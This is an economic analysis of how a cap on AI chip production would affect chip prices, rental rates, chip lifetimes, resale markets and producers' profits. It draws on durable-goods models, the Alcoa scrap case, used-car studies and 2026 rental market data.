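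Even a cap with a known end date would lose some of its effect on prices well before it ended. For example, suppose a new chip lasts five years and earns $10,000 a year after running costs while a cap is in force, but only $4,000 a year once it ends. Ignoring interest, buyers would pay this much for a new chip:

| Years of the cap left | Price of a new chip |
|---|---|
| 5 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $32,000 |
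| 1 | $26,000 |
| 0 | $20,000 |

In the cap's last month, chips are as scarce as ever and users still pay the full rental price, but a new chip sells for little more than it would with no cap. Because producers sell chips rather than rent them out, they lose much of their gain early, while chip owners collect high rents until the cap ends.

In *The Effects of Periodic Quotas Limiting the Stock of Imports of Durables*, Gaudet and Salant (2002) model yearly import limits, based partly on the limits on Japanese cars in the 1980s. In their model, demand keeps growing, and the rental price peaks just before each new allowance begins. The purchase price is already falling by then, because buyers know that more imports will soon be allowed. They conclude that the purchase price is a poor measure of a shortage and that the rental price is a better one.

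Gaudet and Salant's importers can draw on a large supply abroad as soon as a limit resets. Chip factories couldn't respond as quickly, so prices would probably fall more slowly after a cap ended, unless someone had built up a stockpile. Gaudet and Salant also expect that if buyers don't know the size of the next allowance, prices will jump up or down when the government announces it. A cap that an international council reset every year could cause similar jumps.

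Buyers could reasonably doubt that a cap would outlast their chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to China, and a rule permitting them followed within weeks. If governments also raised the allowance whenever chips became expensive, buyers would learn to wait for the next increase. An allowance that shrank as the installed base grew would better help producers commit to limiting future sales, because it would work more like a stock cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let governments adjust quotas in roughly this way.

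Evasion would be worse for producers than repeal, because someone else would make the extra sales. Suppose a stock cap allows 50 machines, but buyers expect 10 illegal ones to appear in the second year. They will pay $90 per machine instead of $100, so the company earns $4,500 from its 50 machines, the same as it earned with no cap. Advanced chips would be difficult to make secretly because so few factories can produce them. The more serious risk is probably that a country stays outside the agreement or leaves it.

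A cap also wouldn't stop producers from shortening the life of chips they had already sold. Arbuzov, Kerman and Tenev (2025), in *From Planned to Dynamic Obsolescence*, model a monopolist that can do this to its product, for instance with a software update. The monopolist does so whenever it can, but it would earn more if it could commit to a fixed life, because buyers expect the change. If a cap kept old chips valuable, buyers would care more about how long Nvidia planned to support them.

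### Destroying an old chip for every new one

A stock cap could also allow a new chip only when someone destroys an old one. If new and old chips were identical, this rule would completely stop producers from undercutting themselves. Suppose 50 machines are in use in the two-year example. Customers without one would pay less than $50 for a year's use. To get a new machine, one of them would first have to buy and destroy an old one that is worth at least $50 to its owner. Nobody would do that, so the producer couldn't gain sales by cutting its price.

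Some owners would want to swap their old chips for new ones, which are better. Suppose a new chip will earn $30,000 over its life after running costs, an old one will earn $5,000, and a new one costs $10,000 to make. Each swap then creates a gain of $15,000.

A single producer could charge almost $25,000 for the new chip and keep nearly all of the gain. But if several producers competed for a limited number of old chips, the price of a new one could fall towards $10,000. An old chip would then be worth up to $20,000, mostly because it would allow its owner to buy a new one. The rule would solve producers' commitment problem, but most of the gain would go to the cloud companies that own the old chips.

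Who holds the right to add a chip would matter under a yearly cap too. Gaudet and Salant found that exporters can earn extra profit by choosing when to sell if each has its own share of an import limit. If anyone can fill the limit, exporters rush to sell before it is reached, and they gain nothing unless the limit is very tight. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving the quotas to manufacturers such as TSMC, which could then charge Nvidia more for each chip. Nvidia might therefore keep little of the gain from higher prices.

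Producers would sell far fewer chips if the replacement rule counted computing power. Goedecke estimates that a B100 does five times the work of an A100 for twice the power, so an owner would have to destroy five A100s to install one B100. Total computing power would stay the same, and the owner would gain mainly from lower running costs. If an A100 costs $0.40 an hour to run and a B100 twice that, the swap saves $1.20 an hour, or about $10,500 a year. The savings would take almost four years to cover a $40,000 price for the new chip.

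Broken chips would presumably count as destroyed, so even a broken A100 could have a price. But if only 1 to 4 percent of chips fail each year, those failures would make room for very few new ones. Producers would have to rely on owners willing to scrap working chips, and would have much less to sell than they do now.

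## Does a longer chip life raise or lower producers' profits?

Suppose chip makers have doubled their shipments every year for a long time, and a unit cap then freezes shipments at last year's number. At that point, last year's chips make up half of all the chips ever sold. If owners retire no chips, that year's new chips make up a third of the total after one year under the cap and a seventh after five.

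Producers could still do well in that market, because buyers pay more for a chip that lasts longer. But longer-lasting chips also leave more old chips in use, which lowers rents.

### How large the installed base is

If last year's chips make up a share s of the stock when the freeze begins, and none retire, then n years later each year's output makes up

$$\frac{s}{1 + ns}$$

of the total. Epoch AI's quarterly table of chip sales adds up to about 20.7 million chips from 2022 to 2025. Producers sold about 8.5 million of them in 2024 and 9.0 million in 2025, although the figures for the last quarter were incomplete. The stock looks much newer in terms of computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old.

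The table shows what would have followed if a cap had frozen output at the 2025 level.

| | Stock at end of 2025 | Sold in 2025 | New share at the start | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 20.7 million | 9.0 million | 44% | 30% | 14% |
| H100-equivalents | 20 million | 13 million | 67% | 40% | 15% |

Although the starting shares differ widely, after five years there would be about six times as much old capacity as new in either case.

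Whether a cap counts chips or weights them by performance matters more for how much it would cut production. If sales in the last quarter of 2025 matched those in the third, producers sold about 10.4 million chips that year, so a unit cap at the 2024 level would have cut their output by about a fifth. New computing power grew 2.7-fold, so a performance-weighted cap at the 2024 level would have cut it by more than 60 percent.

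Epoch AI's growth estimates vary with the years they cover. In its January 2026 data, the computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. Its October 2026 estimate covers only the period since 2024 and gives 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held throughout 2026, producers added more than 30 million H100-equivalents that year, and the total is now above 50 million.

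If the world's AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, today's chips would supply only about 1 percent of it in five years. If a performance-weighted cap froze chip output at today's level, they would supply about a quarter, assuming they all kept working.

These figures count chips sold, and some of those chips aren't running yet. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. So even under a total ban on production, computing power would keep growing for some months as data centres installed the chips they had already bought.

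The figures also ignore retirements, which is reasonable for now because chips sold in 2022 and 2023 supplied only about 9 percent of the total computing power in Epoch AI's table. After several years of a freeze, retirements would matter much more. If every chip lasted eight years, each year's new chips would level off at an eighth of the total.

### Who gains from scarcity

When scarcity makes chips more valuable, owners get a one-time gain on the chips they already hold. Anyone who buys later pays the higher price and earns an ordinary return. Producers gain on each new chip they sell for as long as the cap lasts, but they sell fewer chips.

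Suppose owners hold 20 million chips when a cap limits sales to 9 million a year. Scarcity adds $5,000 to the value of an average old chip and $10,000 to the price of a new one. The owners gain $100 billion at once, while producers collect an extra $90 billion a year on the chips they can still sell. But without the cap, producers would have sold 13 million chips a year at a profit of $20,000 each, so they also lose $80 billion a year on the four million they can't sell. Their net gain is only $10 billion a year, and they would need ten years to gain as much as the owners did.

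Those numbers are invented, and a larger price rise would favour producers more. But under a strict cap, producers need a very large price rise to avoid losing profit. If the cap halves sales, each chip sold has to bring in twice as much profit to keep total profit the same.

This split would hurt Nvidia more than Google. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's chips supplied over 66 percent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, but other companies own most of those chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, or roughly five million H100-equivalents, so it would also gain as an owner.

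A cloud company that has rented out its chips for five years at a fixed price would have to wait to gain, because it can't raise the rent until the contract ends. Until then, its customer benefits. During the 2026 shortage, SemiAnalysis heard of customers dividing up and subletting the clusters they had rented. It expected cloud companies with many H100s and short contracts to gain the most, because they could raise their prices soonest.

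xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was one owner that found a very good tenant. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, which Epoch AI thinks may include a large premium.

Old chips can also rent for more while their producer sells hardly any of them. IFP found that the median on-demand rent for an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later. Over the same period, Nvidia's sales of new H100s and H200s almost stopped. This didn't hurt Nvidia because customers were buying its Blackwell chips instead. Under a production cap, Nvidia couldn't replace lost sales so easily.

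By November 2026, H100 rents had risen almost 60 percent in a year, and Nvidia's share price had fallen by nearly half from its October high, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). This is weak evidence that high rents on old chips hurt Nvidia, because the two changes cover different periods and shares fall for many reasons. But it shows that rising rents don't guarantee a higher share price for the producer.

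### What buyers pay for a longer life

The table gives a chip's price as a multiple of its first-year rental income, for a buyer who wants a 10 percent return. It leaves out running costs.

| Yearly fall in rental income | Chip lasts 5 years | Chip lasts 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 4.0 |

A chip that earns $10,000 in rental income in its first year is worth about $22,400 if that income falls 30 percent a year and the chip lasts five years. It is worth about $40,000 if the income falls 10 percent a year and the chip lasts eight years. When rental income falls quickly, three more years add very little to the price because there is little left to earn. So producers benefit from a longer life mainly if the cap also slows obsolescence.

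A longer life also means fewer replacements. A cloud company with 1,000 chips buys 200 a year if they last five years, but only 125 if they last eight. In this example, it would still spend more on the longer-lasting chips, about $5.0 million a year instead of $4.5 million. The producer would earn more revenue while making fewer chips.

Buyers pay less for a chip's later years when they require a higher return. If they want 25 percent, because credit is tight or they doubt the cap will last, the short-lived chip's price falls from 2.2 to 1.7 times its first-year rental income, and the long-lived chip's from 4.0 to 2.7 times. Even if the long-lived chip's first-year rental income then rose by a fifth, its price would still be about a fifth lower than before.

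Tight credit can therefore raise rents and hurt producers at the same time. Companies that can't borrow to buy new chips may rent old ones instead, while buyers who can borrow pay less for a new chip. 星島日報 mentions tight credit as a possible reason for the rise in H100 rents, which would also fit the fall in Nvidia's share price. If tight credit is the reason, the rise in rents is poor evidence of what a cap would do, because a cap would limit supply without making it harder to borrow.

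The example with 1,000 chips also assumes that rents start at $10,000 however long the chips last. This is unlikely under a cap, because longer lives would put more chips in use and lower rents.

### Tight caps and loose caps

A simple model can combine the higher price per chip with the lower rents. Producers make F chips a year and each lasts L years, so after long enough there are F × L chips in use. All chips work equally well, and each rents for 100 − F × L a year. A new chip costs 40 to make. If money later is worth as much as money now, buyers pay L years' rent for it, and producers' yearly profit is

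$$F\,[\,L(100 - FL) - 40\,]$$

The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that producers always make as many chips as the cap allows.

| Chip life | Profit with a cap of 10 a year | Profit with a cap of 5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| 5 years | 2,100 | 1,675 |
| 8 years | 1,200 | 2,200 |

Under the looser cap, extending chip life from four years to five raises producers' profits slightly, but extending it to eight cuts profits to 40 percent below their four-year level. With eight-year chips, 80 are in use and each rents for only 20, so a new chip sells for 160, compared with 240 when chips last four years. Under the tighter cap, only 40 eight-year chips are in use, so each rents for 60 and a new one sells for 480.

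Producers' yearly revenue in this model always equals the yearly rent on all the chips in use, because buyers pay upfront for all the rent they expect to collect over their chips' lives. With 40 chips renting for 60 each, that is 2,400. A longer chip life keeps more chips in use, which raises total rent until there are 50. Beyond that, the rent per chip falls so far that the total shrinks. Making F chips costs the same however long they last, so profit rises and falls with total rent.

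The turning point is at 50 because this model uses a straight demand line. More generally, the effect on profits depends on ε, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. If ε is above 1, a 10 percent fall in rents increases use by more than 10 percent, so producers gain from a longer chip life. They lose if ε is below 1.

SemiAnalysis described demand in early 2026 as relatively unresponsive to price, at least for the time being. It reasoned that AI tools could return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. If so, longer chip lives would have reduced producers' revenue under those conditions. But if a cap were tight enough to push rents up until many customers cut back, a longer life would begin to raise it.

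Customers can also respond without giving up AI. Epoch AI expects that if computing power becomes scarce, everyday users will move to smaller, cheaper models while others pay more for the best ones. The more easily customers can switch, the higher ε is. Customers with signed contracts and finished products can't change much in a few months, so ε is probably higher over several years than it was in the 2026 shortage.

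### The first years of a cap

The model describes a market after it has settled down, which could take many years. Suppose producers have been making 10 chips a year that last four years, so 40 are in use. A cap then limits them to five a year, and every chip, including those already in use, lasts eight years instead of four. In the long run, 40 chips will again be in use, but for the first four years none of the old chips will go out of use.

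| Year of the cap | Chips in use | Rent per chip | Producers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 60 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 45 | 55 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 1,950 |
| 5 | 55 | 45 | 2,050 |
| 8 and later | 40 | 60 | 2,200 |

The law halves production, but the number of chips in use rises by half because owners keep chips they would have thrown away. Producers earn less than before the cap for four years and more from the fifth year on. They don't make up what they lost until the end of the eighth year.

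The owners do far better. Their chips rise in value from 3,600 just before the cap to 10,500 just after it. That gain of 6,900 is more than three years of the producers' original profit. The owners gain even though rents fall at first, because every chip earns rent for four more years.

A real cap probably wouldn't double the life of every chip at once, so rents would probably be higher in the early years than in the example. But the real stock is also younger. In the example, a quarter of the chips were in their last year of use when the cap arrived, while two-thirds of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. If production stopped growing today, very little of the present stock would be ready to retire for several years.

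Orders already signed could delay producers' gain further. IFP reports that in March 2026 Jensen Huang expected Nvidia to sell at least $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027. If some of those chips were ordered at fixed prices, Nvidia would have to fill those orders before it could charge more, unless the law cancelled them.

### When a cap stops binding

A cap affects output only while producers want to make more chips than it allows. If the stock of old chips grows large enough, they may no longer want to.

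Competing producers keep making chips as long as a new one sells for more than the 40 it costs to make. With the cap of 10 a year, a new chip sells for 160 if chips last eight years and 90 if they last nine. If they lasted ten, making all 10 a year would put 100 chips in use and rents would fall to zero. The price of a new chip falls to 40 at a life of about 9.6 years, so the cap stops binding there. With longer lives, competition would hold output below the cap and reduce profit to zero. The cap of five a year would bind until chips lasted almost twenty years.

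A single producer would cut output below the cap at a much shorter chip life than competing producers would, because it takes into account that each extra chip lowers the price of all the others. If chips last four years, it would want to make 11.25 a year, so a cap of 10 limits it. If they last five years, it would make only 9.2, and if they last eight, about 5.9. Profit therefore falls to 1,200, as in the earlier table, only when rivals fill the cap. A single producer with eight-year chips would earn about 2,256 by making fewer than the cap allows.

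That is also more than the 2,025 it would earn with four-year chips and no cap. It can keep about the same number of chips in use while making far fewer, which lowers its production costs. This assumes it can commit to its future output. Nvidia has several rivals, so the real outcome is probably somewhere between these cases, with Nvidia holding back some chips and its competitors using their full allowance.

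The market in late 2026 shows how quickly a cap could stop limiting sales. In the spring, nearly every chip had a customer waiting. By the end of November, sellers had a sudden surplus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. If regulators had set a cap slightly above the sales of a busy quarter, producers might not have been able to sell everything it allowed.

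A slack cap could still raise today's chip prices if buyers expected it to bind and cause a shortage later in a chip's life, such as in its fourth year. Producers might then make as many chips as the cap allows, and some buyers might store chips until the shortage.

### Growing demand and better chips

Demand for computing will change while the stock of chips is leveling off. Suppose demand grows until each chip in the model rents for 150 − F × L instead of 100 − F × L. The table shows yearly profit with the cap of 10 chips a year.

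| Chip life | Original demand | Higher demand |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 5 years | 2,100 | 4,600 |
| 8 years | 1,200 | 5,200 |

The law hasn't changed, but the cap is now tight, and producers profit most with the longest-lived chips in the table. At 10 percent a year, demand would take a little over four years to grow this much. So a cap that looks loose at first can become very profitable, provided demand grows faster than the stock of chips.

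A longer chip life can also lower producers' profits. If demand shrinks to 80 − F × L, producers earn 1,200 from four-year chips but 1,100 from five-year chips. Producers competing to sell eight-year chips would make fewer than the cap allows. Demand could shrink this much if an international agreement limited what AI companies may do as well as how many chips they can buy.

Under a unit cap, a longer chip life matters less when new chips keep getting faster. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that continues and producers make the same number of chips every year, keeping each chip for eight years instead of four adds only about 15 percent to the total computing power in use, because the older chips are so much slower. Under a performance-weighted cap, the same change doubles the total.

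The risk that old chips will flood the market and ruin producers' profits arises mainly under a performance-weighted cap, and only if the cap is loose. Under a unit cap, old chips threaten profits less, but producers also gain less from a longer chip life.

Better designs could also help producers by making computing power cheaper to produce. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Competition normally forces producers to pass much of a fall in production costs on to buyers. Under a binding performance-weighted cap, producers can't sell more computing power when it becomes cheaper to make, so they have little reason to lower the price. In the model, cutting the cost of a chip from 40 to 20 would raise yearly profit by 200 under the cap of 10, however long chips last.

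Improvements that a cap doesn't count, such as more memory and faster connections between chips, could be worth a lot to producers. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents, a measure that takes both into account, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Customers with the most demanding jobs would have a reason to pay extra for newer chips, and old chips would compete mainly for simpler jobs.

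## Do used chips take sales and profit from their maker?

A producer earns nothing when an owner resells one of its chips, but the first buyer may have paid more for the chip because it could be resold. A chip that will fetch $12,000 in three years is worth more today than the same chip would be if it couldn't be resold. So a market in used chips can raise the price of new ones as well as take customers from them.

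### Two effects on profit

Suppose 120 customers a year each buy a new chip for $40,000, and each chip costs $10,000 to make. The producer makes a profit of $3.6 million a year. After three years the owners want newer chips, but they can't sell their old ones, so they keep them for minor jobs worth $4,000.

Suppose resale becomes possible and a three-year-old chip sells for $12,000. The extra $8,000 in three years is worth about $6,000 today to a buyer who wants a 10 percent return, so the producer can charge $46,000. If 20 of the 120 customers switch to used chips, the producer sells 100 new ones at a profit of $36,000 each, for the same total profit of $3.6 million. Resale raises its profit if fewer than 20 switch and lowers it if more do. The other 80 used chips go to people who would never have bought a new one, so those sales don't reduce the producer's profit.

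*When do secondary markets harm firms?* (Chen, Esteban and Shum, 2013) calls the sales lost to used goods the substitution effect. It calls the gain from resale the allocative effect, because resale moves older goods to the people who value them most. Resale can also worsen Coase's problem, because buyers expect the producer to make extra units later, and those units will eventually compete as used goods too.

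Under a binding cap, the producer would sell its whole allowance even with competition from used chips, because when one customer switches to a used chip, another buys the new one. Used chips can lower the price of new chips but not the number sold. Most old chips would stay in use whether or not their owners could resell them, so resale would add little to the world's computing power. It would mainly move chips to whoever would pay the most for them, which makes a new chip worth more to its first buyer, who can later resell it.

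*Cannibalization and option value effects of secondary markets*, a study of the US concert industry, argues that easier resale helps sellers whose product is scarce and valuable and hurts other sellers. The parallel with chips is limited, because tickets are worthless after the show and promoters never face a growing stock of old ones.

### Aluminium scrap

The best-known legal dispute about used goods was the US government's monopoly case against Alcoa, which for decades was the only American producer of new aluminium. Alcoa's market share was more than 90 percent if the court counted only new metal, 64 percent if it also counted scrap, and 33 percent if it counted scrap but left out the metal that Alcoa used in its own factories.

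In 1945 the appeal judge, Learned Hand, put Alcoa's market share at 90 percent and ruled against the company. He reasoned that nearly all the scrap had once been new metal made by Alcoa. When Alcoa decided how much to produce, it could account for the scrap that would return later, so its control over new metal gave it some control over scrap.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this goes. When Q tons of aluminium are in use each year, the last ton is worth 100 − Q dollars. New metal costs $20 a ton to make, and half of each year's metal comes back as scrap the next year, as good as new. If Alcoa plans ahead, its best long-run price P satisfies

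$$P - c = \frac{(1-m)\,Q}{1-\delta m}$$

where c is the cost of new metal, m the share that returns as scrap and δ what a dollar next year is worth today. An extra ton lowers the price this year and then, through its scrap, in later years as well. A company that ignores the future behaves as if δ were 0. In the table, money next year is worth as much as money now, except in the second row.

| | New metal | Scrap | Price per ton | Alcoa's yearly profit |
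|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recycling | 40 | 0 | $60 | $1,600 |
| Recyclers get scrap free, Alcoa ignores the future | 27 | 27 | $47 | $711 |
| Recyclers get scrap free, Alcoa plans ahead | 20 | 20 | $60 | $800 |
| First users sell their own scrap, Alcoa plans ahead | 22.5 | 22.5 | $110 | $2,025 |

The judge's argument is right about the price. Alcoa can keep the price at $60 despite the scrap by making less new metal. Even at an interest rate of 10 percent, it would charge about $58. But recycling halves its profit, because scrap takes half of its sales.

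The last row is closer to the situation with chips. Users pay $110 a ton because they know they will get $55 back for the scrap, and Alcoa earns more than it would without recycling. Each ton serves users more than once, and Alcoa collects the value of the later uses in advance. Chip owners can also sell their old chips, so chip producers may be able to collect the value of later uses in the same way.

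Economists mostly supported the judge's reasoning, with qualifications. Darius Gaskins argued in 1974 that a monopolist that expects competition from scrap will produce less in its early years. Peter Swan argued in 1980 that recycling would leave Alcoa's long-run price close to the full monopoly price. According to Chen and colleagues, Valerie Suslow's 1986 study of Alcoa's actual market found that the company kept substantial market power despite the scrap.

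No chip maker controls supply the way Alcoa did. If Nvidia makes fewer chips this year to keep used ones scarce in 2030, AMD and Google share the benefit without giving up any sales. A cap would restrain them all, so it might limit later competition from used chips across the industry, much as planning ahead limited Alcoa's competition from recycled aluminum.

### What resale does to car makers

Chen and colleagues studied the same question using a model with three competing car makers, representing General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, and two groups of households, one richer and one poorer. Each household's needs also change at random from year to year, which gives it reasons to trade. They chose the model's parameters to match the US car market from 1994 to 2003, when a new vehicle cost about $23,000 and a used one about $9,000.

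In the model, selling a used car costs its owner $4,400 in fees and trouble. Chen and colleagues first raised this cost to $80,000, which stopped almost all resale. Lowering it from there to zero raised the price of a new car from $22,200 to $23,500, as the allocative effect would suggest. But each maker sold fewer than half as many cars, and its profit fell by 35 percent.

They repeated the comparison under other conditions.

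| Conditions in the model | Change in each maker's profit when resale becomes free |
|---|---|
| Three makers, 11% of used cars lost each year | −35% |
| Two makers | −23% |
| One maker | +18% |
| Three makers, 5% of used cars lost each year | −76% |
| Three makers, 25% of used cars lost each year | +11% |
| Three makers that can commit to future output | +52% |
| Same commitment, but buyers' needs are more alike | −11% |

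Resale hurts carmakers most when used cars last a long time. This is a concern for chip producers because AI chips seem to fail more slowly than cars, and a cap could remove the protection that producers now get from old chips becoming obsolete.

The result is the opposite when carmakers can commit to limiting future output. They produce only about a seventh less than carmakers that can't commit, but with free resale a new car sells for $38,200 instead of $23,500. The price difference is so large because buyers expect output to stay low permanently, which also keeps used cars scarce and raises their resale value. A lasting production cap could have a similar effect on chips.

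The 52 percent figure doesn't apply directly to a cap on chips, because makers in the model choose their own output, whereas a regulator might allow far less. The figures also describe a settled market rather than the first years of a cap, and new cars in the model never improve. Chen and colleagues calculated these effects from a model that fits the car market, without observing a market before and after resale opened. The direction of the effects is therefore more useful than their size. It suggests that resale can help producers that can't expand, even though it can hurt those that keep expanding.

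The effect of resale on profits also depends on how much buyers differ. With commitment, resale raises profits by 52 percent when buyers differ a lot and lowers them by 11 percent when they are more alike, because people with similar needs have less to gain from trading. Buyers of AI chips have different needs. A developer training a large model wants the newest chips in one tightly connected cluster, while a company running a small finished model may be happy with A100s. If every buyer wanted the newest chips, resale would raise the price of new chips much less.

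### Selling processors to people who already own one

Used goods can take sales from their maker even if nobody resells them, because owners can keep using them instead of buying new ones. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More*, estimated a model of the PC processor market in which this is the main form of competition from old products. In the model, Intel and AMD set prices and decide how much to invest in better processors, while computer owners decide whether to upgrade now or wait for something better or cheaper. Demand for new processors depends on which ones people already own, and this changes as they upgrade.

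A producer whose customers all own its last product has a strong reason to improve the next one, even without a rival. If a new processor is worth $400 to its user and the old one is still worth $300, the user will pay only $100 to upgrade. Raising the new processor's value by a quarter, to $500, doubles what the user will pay, to $200.

Goettler and Gordon estimate that processor quality would have improved 4.2 percent faster if AMD hadn't existed. Intel would have had more to gain from each improvement because it could have charged more for it. But the higher prices would have cost consumers $12 billion a year. So a producer that competes mainly with its own old products can still innovate quickly and be very profitable.

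A performance-weighted cap would weaken this incentive as it applies to speed, so producers would have to use features the cap didn't count to persuade customers to upgrade. A unit cap would leave the incentive intact.

### Graphics cards after the cryptocurrency slumps

Large numbers of used Nvidia graphics cards have twice come onto the market. Cryptocurrency miners had bought the cards in bulk to earn digital coins, and many sold them when mining became unprofitable in 2018. Miners sold off cards again in September 2022, when Ethereum, the main currency mined with graphics cards, switched to a system that needs no mining.

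Nvidia's gaming revenue fell both times. Compared with a year earlier, it fell 45 percent to $954 million in the quarter that ended in January 2019, and 51 percent to $1.57 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2022.

Used cards probably explain only part of these falls. The miners who sold cards had also been buying new ones, so Nvidia lost their orders while competing with their used cards. In 2018 the company mainly blamed unsold new cards at shops and distributors. By 2022 the pandemic boom in home computing was also ending. Revenue figures don't show how much of each fall came from gamers buying miners' old cards and how much came from miners no longer buying new ones.

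That makes the slumps a poor guide to a production cap, which would restrict supply while people still wanted chips. They are more relevant to a case where demand for AI fell while a cap was in force. Producers would then face both a large stock of usable old chips and few customers for new ones.

Gamers could also use a miner's card at home without modifying it. A used AI server needs a data centre with enough power and cooling, so after a slump old AI chips would reach new users more slowly than mining cards did, unless their owners kept them in place and rented them out.

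### Markets for used AI chips

Organised trade in used AI chips is new. In July 2026 the Compute Exchange, which had been matching customers with cloud capacity, opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that buyers had asked for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. The company finds a supplier for each request and helps with transport and the sale.

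These are requests, though, and the company published no prices or completed sales. Its chief executive, Carmen Li, also founded a business that sells chip price data, so she has good reason to promote an active market. Still, orders for tens of thousands of chips would be far larger than the eBay listings that many published resale prices come from.

Li presents used chips as the fastest and cheapest way for many organisations to expand, since not every job needs the newest hardware. Whether these purchases hurt Nvidia depends on what the buyers would have done otherwise. If they couldn't have got new chips in the shortage of mid-2026, Nvidia lost nothing and its earlier customers got a better price for their used chips. The same purchase could take a sale from Nvidia in a year when new chips are easy to get.

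A sublet server can replace a new one just as a resold server can, though no chip changes owner. It can also reach the market faster because it is already installed and running. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that, according to brokers, some AI start-ups were quietly trying to sublet servers they had rented.

### The fall in rents in late 2026

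In November 2026 these sources of spare capacity visibly affected prices. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30 to 40 percent within a few weeks, according to The Information. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 reports in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) that the head of Featherless AI, a small AI company, had signed three- to five-year contracts for B200s and B300s at 20 percent below October's average.

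SpaceX, which now includes xAI and its data centres, also cut its prices, according to a SemiAnalysis report summarised in the newsletter post *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026). It lowered the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, close to what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic reportedly wouldn't renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, so SpaceX offered them to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53.

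Short-term rents fell much less than the long contracts. On 2 December, *英伟达算力芯片长期合约面临价格回落 虚实几何？* (2026), from China's Securities Times (证券时报), compared the reports with rents on the platform Ornn. Over the previous month, the B200's rent had fallen by about 2 percent and the B300's by nearly 11 percent, while the H200's had risen by almost 8 percent to $6.70. Parekh gives larger falls from the same platform, such as 16 percent for the H200, because he measures from its peak in early November.

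Rents were still high after the fall. At $6.70, the H200 was about 47% above the $4.56 that Ornn had reported in early September. SpaceX's discounted offer of $5 was also above the September level. At least for short rentals, the fall looks more like a partial retreat from an autumn spike than a collapse.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, disputed the more pessimistic view. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he said rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for tightly connected clusters, and that SpaceX's average rent was going up. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim is compatible with the price cuts, since customers training large models need connected clusters and can't easily replace them with scattered spare servers.

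It also isn't clear how much capacity Anthropic will give up. *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that an Anthropic executive said the rental agreement wouldn't continue past the middle of 2027, while Musk said Anthropic wanted to rent much more. Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, but either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Google was paying $920 million a month under a contract that runs until June 2029.

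Old chips don't seem to have caused the fall. The steepest reported cuts were for the newer Blackwell chips, and H100 rents on another price tracker cited by 证券时报 were still 32 percent higher than a year earlier. 财联社 blames a new US export rule, more expensive credit and delays in building data centres. The rule stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which may free those chips for other customers.

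The expectation of new supply probably also pushed rents down. SemiAnalysis thinks SpaceX cut its prices early because most of its leases are short and many of Nvidia's next chips will arrive in 2027. JPMorgan estimated in June that producers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. A unit cap at the 2026 level would remove seven million chips from the 2027 forecast, so owners would have less reason to find tenants quickly. A similar amount of spare capacity might therefore lower rents less under a cap.

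### Did the fall reach new orders?

A fall in long-term rents should eventually reduce what buyers will pay for new chips. Suppose a chip rents for $5.00 an hour on a long contract and costs $1.00 an hour to run. If the rent falls by 35 percent, the owner earns $2.25 an hour after running costs instead of $4.00, a drop of 44 percent. A buyer who expects the lower rent to last would pay at most $22,500 for a chip that was worth $40,000 before.

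Nvidia could still make a profit at that price. Its gross margin was about 75 percent, so a $40,000 chip would cost it roughly $10,000 to supply. But its gross profit on each chip would fall from $30,000 to $12,500. Because Nvidia's prices are so far above its costs, a lasting fall in rents might lower those prices before it reduced the number of chips sold. The bank Mizuho estimated that a smaller price drop, of 4 to 13 percent, would cut Nvidia's earnings per share in fiscal 2029 by about 6 to 18 percent.

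Nvidia's results showed no sign by early December that used chips were taking its sales. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 110 percent from a year earlier. It forecast that total revenue would rise from $115.8 billion to $130 billion in the next quarter, although that quarter is a week longer. It also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from about 70 percent to 75 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

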